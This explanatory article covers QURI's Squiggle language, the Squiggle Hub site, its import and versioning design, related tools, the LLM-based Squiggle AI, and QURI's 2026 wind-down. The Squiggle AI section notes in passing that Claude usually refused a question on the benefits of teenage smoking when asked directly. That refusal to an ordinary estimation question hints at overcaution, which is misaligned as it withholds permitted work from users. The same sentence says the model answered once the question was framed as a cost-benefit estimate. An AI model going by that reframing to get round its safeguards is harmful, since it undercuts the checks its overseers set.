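# Squiggle Hub and QURI's tools for sharing probabilistic models

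## What is Squiggle Hub, who made it and who keeps it running?

Squiggle Hub is a free, open-source website where people write, store and share numerical estimates with their uncertainty. Each estimate is a model, written as a program in Squiggle, a small programming language. A variable in Squiggle can hold a range of possible values, while a spreadsheet cell normally holds one number. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019, made both the language and the site. It built them mainly for effective altruists, who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and for longtermists, who give special weight to the far future. QURI launched the Hub in August 2023 and stopped developing new software in June 2026, but the site still runs.

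People in this community rely heavily on estimates. A donor comparing two charities may multiply the number of people each one reaches by the benefit per person and the chance that the programme works. All three figures are guesses, but the result is often a single number in a private spreadsheet, so outsiders can't see how uncertain it is or check the steps. In *Guesstimate*, the announcement of his first tool for this kind of work, Gooen (2015) observed that people rarely calculate the uncertainty of their results, even when they know the inputs are very uncertain. He partly blamed the software. The options were mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical programming packages, which were hard to learn and poorly suited to sharing. QURI later gave a similar reason for creating its own language, arguing that a community cannot audit its models if reading them requires expensive software.

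### Calculating with ranges

A probability distribution describes which values a quantity might take and how likely each is. Squiggle users usually write one as `a to b`. Squiggle's *Dist*, the reference page for distributions, describes this as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at a and its 95th at b. Someone who writes `1 to 10` is 90% confident that the true value lies between 1 and 10, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. A lognormal distribution has only positive values and a long right tail, and the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for modellers, recommends considering it for any quantity that must be positive and has no upper limit.

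If a model multiplies two independent quantities, `(1 to 10) * (1 to 10)`, where learning one gives no information about the other, the 90% interval for the product is about 2 to 51. This is narrower than the range of 1 to 100 that comes from multiplying the endpoints.

Logarithms show why. In base 10, each factor becomes a bell curve with 90% of its probability between 0 and 1. Its centre is 0.5, so the factor's median is √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so the product's centre is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its median is 10. If the factors are independent, their variances add, so the distance from the centre to either end of the 90% interval grows from 0.5 to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, rather than to 1. The interval therefore runs from 0.29 to 1.71 on the logarithmic scale, which is 1.96 to 50.9 in ordinary numbers.

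The two factors are rarely extreme at the same time: the chance that both come out at 10 or more is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. Other pairs, such as 5 and 25, can also multiply to more than 100, but the total chance of a product above 100 is still only about 1%. The range from 1 to 100 is therefore roughly a 98% interval. It would be a 90% interval if the two factors always rose and fell together, so a modeller has to ask whether the inputs share a cause. The long right tail also raises the mean of the product to about 16, compared with a median of 10, and someone who wants to maximise expected value needs the mean.

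Few real models can be solved this easily on paper. Squiggle relies largely on Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of answers. The Hub's default at launch was 1,000 samples, and users could raise it. That is enough for a first look, but estimates near the ends of the range are somewhat imprecise. In the example above, only about 50 of the 1,000 results fall beyond the 95th percentile, so the estimated upper end of the interval would typically fall between 48 and 55.

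QURI's introductory example estimates the number of piano tuners in New York City. The 2022 version takes a population of `8.1M to 8.4M`, multiplies it by the share of people with a piano (`0.002 to 0.01`), and divides by the number of pianos per tuner (`2k to 50k`). This gives a median of just under four tuners, with a 90% interval from below one to about 22. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs make the result hard to believe. A comment in the code warns that the author picked the last range partly to make the graphs look better. Squiggle's results reflect only the uncertainty that the author includes in the model, so readers need to be able to see the assumptions.

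The same example shows how the notation has changed. It gave the population's yearly growth as `-0.01 to 0.05`, which the early version of the language accepted. According to the later reference page, `to` cannot be used with values of zero or less, because it creates a lognormal distribution, which cannot contain them. An author would now write `normal({p5: -0.01, p95: 0.05})`.

Squiggle's *Introduction* describes it as a tool for estimates that rest more on intuition than on data, and it deliberately leaves out a good deal. It cannot do Bayesian inference, which uses observed data to revise a model's assumptions. It runs large models much more slowly than specialised statistical languages, and the *Introduction* warns users to expect mathematical bugs.

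### From Guesstimate to the Hub

Gooen, who had a background in engineering, left his job in 2015 to build Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet in which any cell can be a probability distribution. He released a public beta on 30 December 2015. He told an interviewer for Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016) that business, political and personal decisions were harder to optimise than engineering systems because they involved far more uncertainty, and that making uncertainty easy to work with seemed like the first step.

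Guesstimate ran about 5,000 samples per calculation and treated ranges much as Squiggle does now. Guesstimate's *input types* gives the same rule as Squiggle for lognormal ranges, with the endpoints at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Guesstimate's models were meant to be shared publicly, and a footnote in *Guesstimate* raised the possibility of linking them, which is also the idea behind the Hub. For example, one person might estimate the earnings from a risky investment, and another could use that figure to decide when to exercise stock options.

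Gooen later did forecasting research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to an early account by QURI, the organisation was started in 2019 to house future projects of Parallel Forecast, a venture by Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros. Gooen was soon running QURI. He joined full time in 2020, together with the researcher Nuño Sempere, according to the timeline in QURI's *About*. The software engineer Slava Matyuhin joined in 2022. In 2023 QURI absorbed Guesstimate, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities became QURI's fiscal sponsor, handling employment and operations.

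Squiggle's early-access release was in 2022. Separate lists of posts in LessWrong's *Squiggle* and EA Forum's *Squiggle* date the announcement to 3 August 2022, and QURI's own timeline gives the same year. Some secondary pages wrongly date the release to 2020, probably by confusing it with the first descriptions of the language. LessWrong's list shows that Gooen wrote about a "Squiggly language" in September 2020 and published an overview that November.

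By then Gooen thought that Guesstimate suited small models but broke down on larger ones. A model written in plain text could grow larger, and its authors could use programmers' tools to track and review changes. Public web applications for sharing and discussing models were already on the list of future work. Matyuhin and Gooen built one, Squiggle Hub, and announced it on 5 August 2023. At first, every model on it was public. Private models and the ability to import one model into another came later.

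Squiggle was cheap to develop for a new programming language. EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* reports that by June 2022 QURI had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That money paid for all of QURI's work, including its forecasting research. Gooen later estimated that fewer than two full-time staff had worked on Squiggle, for less than two years.

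### A middle path between spreadsheets and code

At the launch, QURI presented Squiggle and the Hub as a "middle path" between spreadsheets and programming environments. Spreadsheets serve a broad public that mostly does not program. They handle long lists of numbers and update immediately after every change. Programming environments can hold very large bodies of code and connect to almost anything, but they require much more skill, and programmers usually have to build any polished visual display themselves. QURI wanted to keep the quick visual feedback of spreadsheets and add room for small and medium-sized programs, which it put at perhaps 50,000 lines at most. In return it accepted some limits, such as a fixed set of charts, which makes models look alike but means that people writing them don't have to design their own.

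Computational notebooks such as Jupyter, which mix runnable code with text and results, already do some of what Squiggle Hub does. QURI thought they were good for editing and demonstrations but poor as parts of a larger body of code. That objection makes sense given how the Hub was meant to be used. In one of the launch scenarios, a researcher publishes estimates of the value of work in AI alignment, AI policy and biosafety. A second person imports them into a model for choosing donations, which then changes whenever the first researcher revises the estimates. A notebook that people read from top to bottom is awkward to build into another model this way. QURI left open the option of adding something like notebooks later.

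A commenter on Squiggle's 2022 release had already asked whether there was enough room between Guesstimate, which covered simple models, and Stan and PyMC3, two established statistical modelling tools that could handle complicated ones. Gooen replied that Stan and PyMC3 suit data analysis on large datasets, whereas Squiggle suits personal estimates that other people must be able to learn from and audit. Squiggle also starts a small model in under a tenth of a second, while the statistical tools can take ten seconds or more. These differences are real, but they don't show how many people needed such a language. QURI itself called the middle path "neglected and promising" and expected users to need time to work out what to do with it. The gap may also have gone unfilled because few people want it filled, and Gooen's experience with the commercial side somewhat supports this.

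### Why it did not become a business

Guesstimate started as a company. Gooen tried to make it profitable and concluded that he would have to turn it into a different product. The products most likely to sell were specialised ones, such as an application for estates and property, which would have been of little use to effective altruists. He also expected venture capital investors to push for that kind of change. Causal, a commercial tool for modelling with uncertainty, raised venture capital, moved towards financial modelling and was then sold to another company.

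Someone once suggested that Gooen could build a profitable company first and do the altruistic work in its research arm, which would give him steadier revenue, prestige and experience of running an organisation. Gooen answered that a business could easily take six to 20 years, while he was planning for effects within ten to 30. Another participant in the discussion warned against splitting his attention.

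He returned to the question in June 2026, in the replies to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026). He wrote that the market was small and that he had never been sure which product might take off. His main goal was to help effective altruist and rationalist researchers, which he found more motivating than selling to large companies. He added that language models had become so capable that he no longer knew whether Squiggle offered enough to support a large company. Some of this is preference rather than evidence about demand, but he did have experience trying to sell the earlier product. He conceded that a co-founder with a head for business might have made a difference.

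### Maintenance mode since June 2026

QURI announced on 19 June 2026 that it would develop no new software and do no new research. Gooen, who had been most of the team for the past year, was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He felt short of money for computing power and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. After long deliberation, he judged that the new job would do more good in expectation than continuing with QURI. He said he was unlikely to return full-time.

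His departure left QURI with no full-time employees. Gooen stayed on as president of the board, with a couple of part-time contractors. Squiggle Hub and Guesstimate were to keep running, along with RoastMyPost, another of QURI's web tools. QURI promised to pay for hosting, install security updates, update the outside software the sites depend on, and review volunteers' contributions as time allowed. It planned to close two forecasting sites, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working properly. Committed funding would cover servers, upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping for at least four years, so until mid-2030 or later. Gooen expected the costs to fall and was not worried about them. The promise is modest and therefore fairly credible, but it does not include major changes to the Hub.

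Within a day Dawn Drescher, who was trying to return to AI safety grantmaking, offered to take QURI over. She wanted to move it towards ranking and clustering and run it as an incubator for new projects. She thought this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen's reply was friendly but discouraging. He thought a takeover made most sense for someone who wanted to run Guesstimate and Squiggle, and he was hesitant even about that. "There aren't staff or much IP at all," he wrote, only a simple brand and a small community that knew QURI's history, so a new organisation might do just as well.

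The other obstacle was money, which QURI had struggled to raise even though it usually asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. By then, most effective altruist funders concentrated on technical AI safety or biological risks. Two funds that had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, the Future Fund and a forecasting fund at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, had closed fairly quickly. Drescher agreed that everything depended on funding, and the thread ends without an agreement. On 22 June Gooen published a collection of old drafts and notes, some from 2017. Since then, QURI appears not to have announced a new owner or a return to development.

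## How does a model get published, revised and reused on the Hub?

Anyone can read a public model on Squiggle Hub, but you need an account to save one. Each model has a short name and an owner, which is either one user or a group whose members can all edit the model. The owner and name form the model's web address, and other models use the same pair to import it. In QURI's launch scenario, a researcher named Ovidia estimates the value of alignment, AI policy and biosafety work, and other people use her estimates in their models. If she saved them as `cause-values`, other people would refer to them as `ovidia/cause-values`.

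When Squiggle Hub launched in August 2023, all models on it were public. On 22 August, version 0.8.4 of Squiggle added private models, which only the owner or members of the owning group can open. This suits half-finished work, which people may not want strangers to quote. The Hub also has a tool called Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write models. Its output starts out private too, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki.

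Every time Ovidia saves a change, the Hub adds a revision and keeps the old ones, so readers can see earlier versions of her model. The standalone playground produces links to share but cannot save a model that changes over time, so Squiggle's *Introduction* recommends it for prototypes.

A visitor to the model's page sees the code and the results side by side. If the program ends with the name of a variable, the Hub shows that variable as the result and folds the others, so the author decides what people see first. Comments that start with `/**` appear next to the variable they describe. In the piano-tuner model, the author could have used one to put the warning about the doubtful range beside the number. Because the other variables are folded, a hurried visitor may look at the main result and never open the assumptions.

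### Imports and exports

Eskil, the second person in the scenario, wants to use Ovidia's estimates to choose between donations. When the Hub opened, his only option would have been to copy her code into his own model.

QURI had been trying for some time to let one Squiggle file use code from another. *Squiggle CLI*, an experimental command-line tool from 2022, replaced each `@import(...)` line with the full text of another file. The opening proposal in *Simple file import system*, a design discussion on GitHub, also identified imports by file path. Another participant objected that Squiggle might run in places without such files, and wanted a layer between the import line and the stored code. The eventual system has such a layer, called a linker, which uses the name in the import line to fetch code from the Hub or from a neighbouring file on someone's computer.

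QURI released experimental imports on 7 November 2023, in version 0.8.6. Ovidia marks what she wants to offer with the word `export`. The figures here are invented, in arbitrary units of value:

```squiggle
/** Value of ten years of alignment work */
export alignment = 10 to 1000
export biosafety = 5 to 300
```

Eskil is considering a grant that he thinks would add between 0.1% and 0.4% to the value of all alignment work:

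```squiggle
import "hub:ovidia/cause-values" as ovidia

contribution = 0.001 to 0.004
grantValue = ovidia.alignment * contribution
grantValue
```

The prefix `hub:` points to Squiggle Hub, and `as ovidia` names the imported model inside Eskil's code. His grant has a median of 0.2 units, with a 90% interval from about 0.018 to 2.2. If Ovidia then becomes more pessimistic and changes her first line to `5 to 500`, the median will be 0.1 the next time Eskil loads his model, even though he hasn't changed his own code.

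Exports can also be functions. In another launch scenario, a small research organisation publishes a function that takes a person and a health intervention and returns the intervention's expected value for that person. Whoever writes a function can restrict its inputs. QURI's example, `appleStockPrice(t: [2023, 2060])`, accepts only dates from 2023 to 2060, so nobody who imports it can use it to estimate a share price in 2100. This helps because the person who imports a function may know much less about its limits than the person who wrote it.

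It doesn't protect against a bad estimate within those limits. If Ovidia has overrated alignment work by a factor of ten, Eskil's results contain the same error, and so does any model that imports them. As a partial remedy, QURI imagined that someone with a good reputation could estimate how overconfident everyone else is, and others could import her corrections. They would then depend on her being right, although checking one person's record may be easier than checking everyone's.

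Readers need at least to see where a number came from. QURI's change log, *Releases*, lists a February 2024 version that added separate tabs for imports and exports. The Hub also began to show a card describing the imported model when a reader pointed at an import line. QURI was still making the `export` keyword more robust in June 2024, seven months after the first release.

### Does an import follow the latest version?

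The import line gives the model's owner and name but no version, so by default the software fetches whatever the Hub currently holds under that name. The scenario depends on this, because Eskil wants his figures to change when Ovidia revises hers.

Observable, a site for computational notebooks, ran into the drawback early. In its forum thread *Importing functions between notebooks*, a user asked whether importing someone else's function meant relying on that person not to change or delete it. The reply was that it did at that early stage. Observable planned to "pin" imports by default, fixing them to the version the author first loaded. Users could already pin an import to a published version by hand.

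Squiggle's current code also has pins, as part of a larger change. In version 0.10, released in January 2025, QURI rewrote the code that runs linked models. Squiggle normally runs in the reader's browser, which has to collect everything Eskil's model depends on before it can finish the calculation. The new design treats each model as a module and never alters a module once it has loaded. It also gives each module a hash, a short string calculated from its contents, so changing even one character of the code produces a new module with a new hash.

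When Eskil opens his model, the software reads its import line and fetches Ovidia's module, then any modules hers imports, and so on until it reaches modules that import nothing. It calculates imported modules first, so Ovidia's output is ready before it calculates Eskil's. It stores each output under the module's hash and the run's settings, such as the number of samples, and can reuse that output if the same combination comes up again. When Eskil edits his contribution figure, the software recalculates his module but can keep Ovidia's output. If he makes another change during a slow run, it can abandon the old calculation. If Ovidia's model also imports Eskil's, neither can be calculated first, and the software reports a circular import.

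The design resembles Git, a version-control system that also identifies stored content by its hash and leaves existing objects unchanged. But this part of Squiggle is not meant to keep history, as Git is. The browser discards modules that the current model no longer needs, and it can discard the rest once the reader closes the page. The Hub's revision history is a separate system that stores the versions people chose to save, and it existed before the 0.10 rewrite.

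A pin specifies the hash of the module to load. If the code that arrives has a different hash, the software rejects it and the import fails. Without a pin, the software looks up the module by name once and keeps that version while the model stays open, so Eskil would see Ovidia's new estimate only after reloading the page.

QURI does not appear to have documented a way to set pins on the Hub, so it is safest to assume that imports there follow the latest version. A pin on Ovidia's model would keep only her own code from changing. Any estimates she had imported from a third person without a pin could still change.

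A cited result can change even when the citation links to an exact revision, because the revision preserves the model's own code but doesn't fix the version of the code it imports. Suppose a report quotes Eskil's median of 0.2 and links to the revision that produced it. A reader who follows the link after Ovidia's change will run Eskil's old code with her new estimate and get 0.1. The safest way to make a citation last is to paste the imported code into a separate copy of the model. The GitHub discussion had proposed automating this under the name "bundling", and *Squiggle CLI* already worked more or less that way. However, the copy will miss any corrections that Ovidia makes later.

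### Getting the same numbers twice

Live imports make it easier to build on someone else's estimate, but they also make results harder to reproduce exactly. Even a model with no imports used to give slightly different answers on each run, because Monte Carlo sampling relies on random draws.

Computers usually produce such random draws with a formula, whose starting point is called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Squiggle had relied on JavaScript's built-in generator, which doesn't let the programmer choose a seed. In May 2024 QURI replaced it with one that does, and promised that the same model with the same seed would always give the identical result. The change could make some models take up to twice as long to run, but QURI hoped to make up the lost speed through other improvements.

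A stable seed makes an estimate repeatable but no more accurate. For example, the product of two ranges of `1 to 10` has a true 95th percentile of 50.9, but with 1,000 samples, one run might give 49 and another 53. Fixing the seed could give every reader 53, with the same error. To find out how much a result depends on chance, a reader can change the seed or raise the number of samples.

A model can also stop working when the language changes. Later versions of Squiggle reject the growth range in the early piano-tuner model. Version 0.9.3, released in February 2024, stopped accepting variable names that began with a capital letter, which version 0.9.0 had allowed by accident, so models that used such names would no longer run. Squiggle's playground has let users choose the language version, apparently since the first half of 2024, so an old model can still run in the version it was written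 for.

To let others reproduce a figure exactly, a person has to record the model's revision, the code of everything it imports, the seed, the number of samples and the language version. For most rough estimates, this isn't worth the effort. If the 90% interval runs from 0.018 to 2.2, no decision should depend on the third digit of the median. A changed import matters more because it can halve the answer.

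### Relative value functions

Eskil wants to know which of two grants is better, and comparing two separate estimates can give him a poor answer. Suppose he thinks each of two alignment grants would contribute `0.001 to 0.004` of the value of alignment work, independently of the other. Each is then worth 0.018 to 2.2 units. A reader who sees only those two intervals and treats them as independent will conclude that the first grant could be worth anything from a thirtieth of the second to 30 times as much.

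Most of that uncertainty is irrelevant to the choice. Both intervals are wide because nobody knows how valuable alignment work is, but that value is the same for both grants. If V is the value of the field and a and b are the two contributions, the ratio is (V × a) / (V × b), which equals a / b. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.38 to 2.7. Eskil still can't say which grant is better, but he knows that one is unlikely to be 30 times as valuable as the other.

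On the logarithmic scale, V alone would put each end of a grant's interval 1 from the centre, and the contribution figure alone would put it 0.3 away. Together they give a distance of √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. If the reader treats the two grants as independent, the distance for their ratio is 1.04 × √2, or about 1.48, which is a factor of 10^1.48, or about 30. With V cancelled out, the distance is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.43, which is a factor of 2.7.

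A relative value function keeps this information. It takes any two items and returns a distribution for how much more valuable one is than the other. In simplified form, Eskil's could look like this:

```squiggle
import "hub:ovidia/cause-values" as ovidia

grants = {
  first: ovidia.alignment * (0.001 to 0.004),
  second: ovidia.alignment * (0.001 to 0.004)
}
relativeValue(a, b) = grants[a] / grants[b]
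```

Squiggle does the division sample by sample. In each of the 1,000 draws, both grants use the same value for alignment, so it cancels. If someone copies the two intervals into a report or spreadsheet, the copy loses this correlation. A table of comparisons would preserve it, but 100 items would require 4,950 pairwise comparisons, whereas a function can compute any of them when needed.

The method still needs a good model. If Eskil has overlooked a cause that the two grants share, the function won't account for it. Ratios also cause problems when an item may be worthless or harmful. Dividing by a value near zero gives an enormous number, and "minus three times as valuable" is hard to interpret. Comparing differences would make more sense for such items.

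QURI described the format in May 2023, before the Hub existed, and later built support for it into the site. The Hub stores the list of items, called a definition, separately from the functions that compare them, so several people can make estimates for the same list and readers can see where they disagree. At launch, QURI called the feature experimental, partly broken and undocumented, and promised improvements. The definitions page was still labeled "experimental" in May 2026, the month before QURI went into maintenance mode. The feature will probably stay experimental unless a volunteer develops it further.

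### What QURI planned and what it shipped

QURI published its plans for the Hub with the launch announcement and listed some of them in a Squiggle model. It fairly quickly delivered the features most needed for sharing models.

| Planned in August 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Private models | Available from 22 August 2023 |
| Imports between models | Experimental from 7 November 2023, with improvements into 2024 |
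| Support for years and dates | Shipped; Squiggle now has a type for dates |
| Better ways to present and describe models | Partly shipped, through tags, tooltips and cards for imported models |
| Models made up of several files | Apparently not shipped, though imports meet some of the need |
| Links with Google Sheets, Guesstimate, GitHub and other applications | Apparently not shipped |
| Improvements to relative value functions | Still experimental in May 2026 |

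The lack of integration with other applications probably mattered more than the lack of multi-file models. An author can split a large model into several smaller ones and import them, but someone who keeps figures in Google Sheets has to copy them over by hand, and again whenever they change.

In May 2026, the *Introduction* in QURI's Squiggle documentation still listed "essentially no support for libraries or modules (yet)" among the language's weaknesses, although imports had arrived in November 2023. The sentence was presumably written before then. A newcomer who believed it would have copied and pasted other people's code instead of importing it.

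## How do the playground, VS Code, Observable and Squiggle AI fit around the Hub?

People could run Squiggle in several places before the Hub opened. QURI's *Integrations* (October 2022), a documentation page, already listed an extension for the code editor VS Code, a library for Observable notebooks and two packages for JavaScript programmers. Models made with these tools stayed on the author's computer or inside a notebook. The Hub gave people a common place to keep Squiggle models. Squiggle AI came later and runs on the Hub.

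All these tools use the same two packages. The first contains the language and, according to its guide, QURI's *Squiggle language*, gives programmers a single function, `run`, which executes Squiggle code supplied as text and returns the results. The second contains the charts, editor and viewer as components for React, a JavaScript library for building web pages from reusable parts. Its guide, QURI's *Squiggle components*, gives developers a choice of a chart that shows only results, an editor or a complete playground. The Hub, the standalone playground and the editable examples in Squiggle's documentation all use these components, so a model looks and behaves much the same in each.

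QURI keeps the VS Code extension, the documentation, the Hub and both packages in one code repository, so when it changed the language, it could update the rest at the same time. In February and June 2024, for example, QURI released versions of the VS Code extension whose only change was the latest Squiggle. The Observable and Obsidian integrations were outside the repository and fell behind.

Outside developers could build on the packages too, but few seem to have done so. QURI's language package, *squiggle-lang*, had 74 downloads from npm, the JavaScript package registry, in one week around April 2025. That figure probably includes automated downloads.

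For someone choosing between the tools, the main difference is where the model ends up and how it reaches other people.

| Tool | Where the model is | How other people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | In a link that the author keeps | The author sends the link |
| VS Code extension | In files on the author's computer | The author sends the files or puts them in a shared repository |
| Observable library | In a notebook on Observable | They open the notebook's page |
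| Obsidian plugin | In the author's notes | The author shares the note |
| Squiggle AI | In a private run on the Hub | The author saves it as a Hub model and makes it public |
| Squiggle Hub | On the Hub | They open its page or import it |

### The playground

The playground has an editor on the left and a viewer on the right. When Autorun is on, the results update as the author types. For a slow model, the author can turn it off and run the code by hand. Users can jump from a chart to the line of code behind it, or select one variable and hide the rest. QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* announced syntax highlighting and autocomplete for the editor, and in 2024 QURI added a profiler, which helps authors find the slow parts of a model.

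In *Announcing Squiggle Hub*, the launch post of August 2023, QURI wrote that Squiggle handled very wide ranges, such as `5 to 5M`, much better than Guesstimate. Monte Carlo sampling produces a list of numbers, which the software then has to plot. A histogram, which counts samples in bars of equal width, shows such wide ranges poorly. If 50 bars covered zero to 5 million, the first would hold about three-quarters of the samples, and a reader could not see that the median is only 5,000.

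Squiggle uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each sample with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together. For heavily skewed results, it does this on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the samples out enough to show a shape. Authors can also choose the axis scale, including one that works like a logarithmic scale but accepts negative values, which is useful for a project that may lose money.

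The standalone page cannot save changes, so a colleague with a link to a model needs a new link whenever the author corrects a figure.

### Files on a computer

VS Code is a free editor that programmers use for many languages. QURI's extension colours the code in files ending in `.squiggle` and adds a button that opens a preview. According to QURI's *Squiggle For VS Code*, the preview updates as the user edits and saves the file.

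Squiggle's *Introduction* recommends VS Code for larger setups. Someone with 20 files can search them all at once, rename a variable throughout and keep a history in Git with a note on each change. None of this needs a Hub account, and the work stays private until the author shares it. But readers have to install VS Code and the extension, or copy the code somewhere else, before they can see a chart.

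### Notebooks on Observable and Obsidian

Sam Nolan, who wrote several charity analyses on Observable, made a notebook of Squiggle components that other notebooks can import. In a short example, Nolan (2023) imported three items from it, created a project and ran `(10 to 100) * (5 to 20)` in a separate cell.

Observable lets authors combine Squiggle with other controls. For example, a demonstration in a later copy of the library estimates how many tennis balls fit into a bus. A checkbox doubles the bus's height for a double-decker, a slider sets the worst case for how tightly the balls pack, and JavaScript prints the mean of the estimate in a sentence.

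The demonstration also contains a mistake. It calculates a ball's volume from the square of the diameter instead of the cube of the radius, which makes each ball about 120 times too big. The median for a single-decker is therefore about 2,500 balls, while the correct formula gives almost 300,000. The formula is visible to everyone, so a reader who checks it can find the error.

The instructions for the original library also caused trouble. In March 2023, David Reinstein commented on Nolan's notebook to ask what kind of notebook he should import the library into. He then found that the example called a function that did not exist, and posted a correction. In June, another user, Stan Pinsent, thanked him after losing a lot of time to the same error.

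When the Hub launched, QURI said that the Observable and Obsidian support used an old version of Squiggle, which it planned to update eventually. The update on Observable was only partial. Nolan's list of notebooks dates his original to 19 March 2023, almost five months before the launch, so he apparently never updated it. The copy with the tennis balls dates from January 2024 and is set to load version 0.9.2 or a later 0.9 release. It is a better starting point than the original, but it can't load version 0.10 unless someone changes that setting.

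Jesse Hoogland's plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking application, adds a Run button to blocks of Squiggle code in a note and shows the result there. He released it in October 2022. By January 2026 it had about 3,600 downloads, but only three in the latest week. In May 2026 Obsidian's plugin directory still offered version 0.1.2 and listed its last update as four years earlier.

### Squiggle AI

QURI had found that even experts struggled with basic programming and often made errors in their models. Around the start of 2025 it released Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write the code. A user signs in to the Hub, types a question and gets back a working model with charts. One early example was about whether a ten-person nonprofit should pay for the messaging service Slack. In the model, each user saves one to four hours a month by being able to search old messages, and the subscription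 returns about ten times its cost. A reader who thinks the saving is a tenth as large can see that the subscription would only break even.

Most language models knew little Squiggle, because the language was so young. Before Squiggle AI, QURI had put all its documentation on one page so that people could paste it into Claude, Anthropic's language model. Squiggle AI supplies about 20,000 tokens of documentation automatically (a token is a word or part of a word). It then takes the language model through up to four steps, which QURI described in *Introducing Squiggle AI*:

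1. **Generate.** The language model writes a first version from the user's request, with some tests.
2. **Fix errors.** The software runs the code. If it fails, the language model tries to repair it, and this repeats until the code runs.
3. **Check estimates.** The language model looks at the results and changes the code if a test fails or a number looks suspicious.
4. **Document.** The language model explains the variables and tidies the code to match QURI's style guide.

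QURI split the work up because language models tended to neglect parts of very long prompts. It also compiled a long list of the mistakes the models made in Squiggle and wrote automatic checks for common ones.

The user decides how often to repeat the last two steps and can skip them. QURI advised people to skip them at first, generate two to four versions of the same model and improve only their favourites. This uses few resources, but the first drafts have only been checked to make sure their code runs. More rounds of checking and documenting seemed to help up to a point, though QURI had tested this only informally.

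At launch, Squiggle AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most runs took between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost $0.10 to $0.35 and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. QURI paid unless users supplied their own access key. In the months before launch, 30 people outside the team had run the tool 168 times, which would cost about $17 to $59 in total at those prices. Runs often stalled because they hit rate limits or because the account with the language model's provider had run out of money.

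### How far to trust the results

QURI had no quantitative measure of the quality of Squiggle AI's models. Nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects, so there is little to score a model against, and QURI thought formal tests would be complex and expensive. It offered informal evidence instead. Gooen, the main user, now needed 10 to 30 minutes for a model that used to take him two or three hours. Participants in three workshops, about 20 people in total, strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. This is decent evidence that Squiggle AI saves effort, but not that its estimates are good.

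QURI warned that Squiggle AI's outputs were often highly overconfident, even though the prompts cautioned against this, and that they often left out important considerations. Different runs often reached very different results. One published example put the social benefit of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called "clearly overconfident". QURI included it because Claude usually refused such questions when asked directly, but would answer them as part of a cost-benefit estimate. QURI had usually picked each published example from two or three attempts, so the examples were not typical output.

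One example of how to use a model like this comes from the LessWrong comments, where a reader asked about the EU rule that caps must stay attached to plastic bottles. Gooen ran the question through Squiggle AI several times, twice with background information from the search service Perplexity, because Squiggle AI could not search the web. Both of those runs estimated a cost of about €5.1 billion and a benefit of roughly 30 to 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The models valued each QALY at around €50,000 to €150,000, so even the top of both ranges gives a benefit of €450 million, less than a tenth of the cost.

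Gooen thought this was reasonable as a first pass but distrusted the benefit figure. The language model had guessed it directly instead of building it up from parts, and the range looked "wildly overconfident" to him if it was meant to include sea life. At €150,000 per QALY, the rule would need to produce 34,000 QALYs to break even, about 11 times the top of the range, so anyone defending the rule can see how far off the benefit figure would have to be. The agreement between the two runs adds little evidence, because they used the same language model and the same background information.

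### Later upgrades

QURI later moved Squiggle AI to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which seemed able to write models of about 500 lines instead of 200. By January 2026 QURI had upgraded it again, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and reported that it wrote better code in first tests.

It is unclear whether Squiggle AI still works. When Gooen announced maintenance mode in June 2026, he promised to keep the Hub running but did not mention Squiggle AI. An ordinary Squiggle model runs in the reader's browser and costs QURI almost nothing, whereas Squiggle AI has to call another company's language model every time. Somebody has to pay for those calls, and the company may retire the model. If Squiggle AI stopped working, models saved from it would still run, because they are ordinary Squiggle code.

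### Why not use Python?

Some people who liked the idea of Squiggle did not want to learn a new language. One EA Forum commenter said they were "multiple times more likely" to use a Python library. *Announcing Squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle* introduced such a library, which its author and Rethink Priorities supported independently of QURI.

A QURI contractor argued for a separate language in *What is estimational programming*. Python notebooks can express uncertainty, and readers can check them more easily than spreadsheets, but drawing a distribution takes a lot of routine code. The essay compared 15 lines of Python with one line of Squiggle.

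After Squiggle AI was released, a commenter raised a sharper version of the objection, arguing that marimo, a newer kind of Python notebook, could make models written with the statistics library PyMC just as interactive as Squiggle's. Marimo already had free hosting, sharing, an online editor and an AI assistant. The commenter conceded that PyMC might be somewhat more cumbersome for just chaining a few distributions together, but doubted that this justified maintaining a language and a web server. PyMC could probably also handle more complicated models.

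Gooen replied that marimo was about a year old and seemed to be the work of two people. He had seen promising projects fade before, including the programming languages ReasonML and ReScript, which had excited QURI. Others had urged QURI to use OCaml, but the lead developers of a numerical library for it then left. He said Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimate and QURI could easily change it. He admitted that this approach took a lot of work and did not rule out switching later. He added that most of Squiggle AI did not depend on the Squiggle language and could produce Python instead.

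His reply is a good reason not to have switched to marimo then, but a weaker argument for having a separate language at all, because Squiggle also depended on very few people. The last full-time one left about 18 months later. A Python library would at least have been built on a language that a large community maintains.

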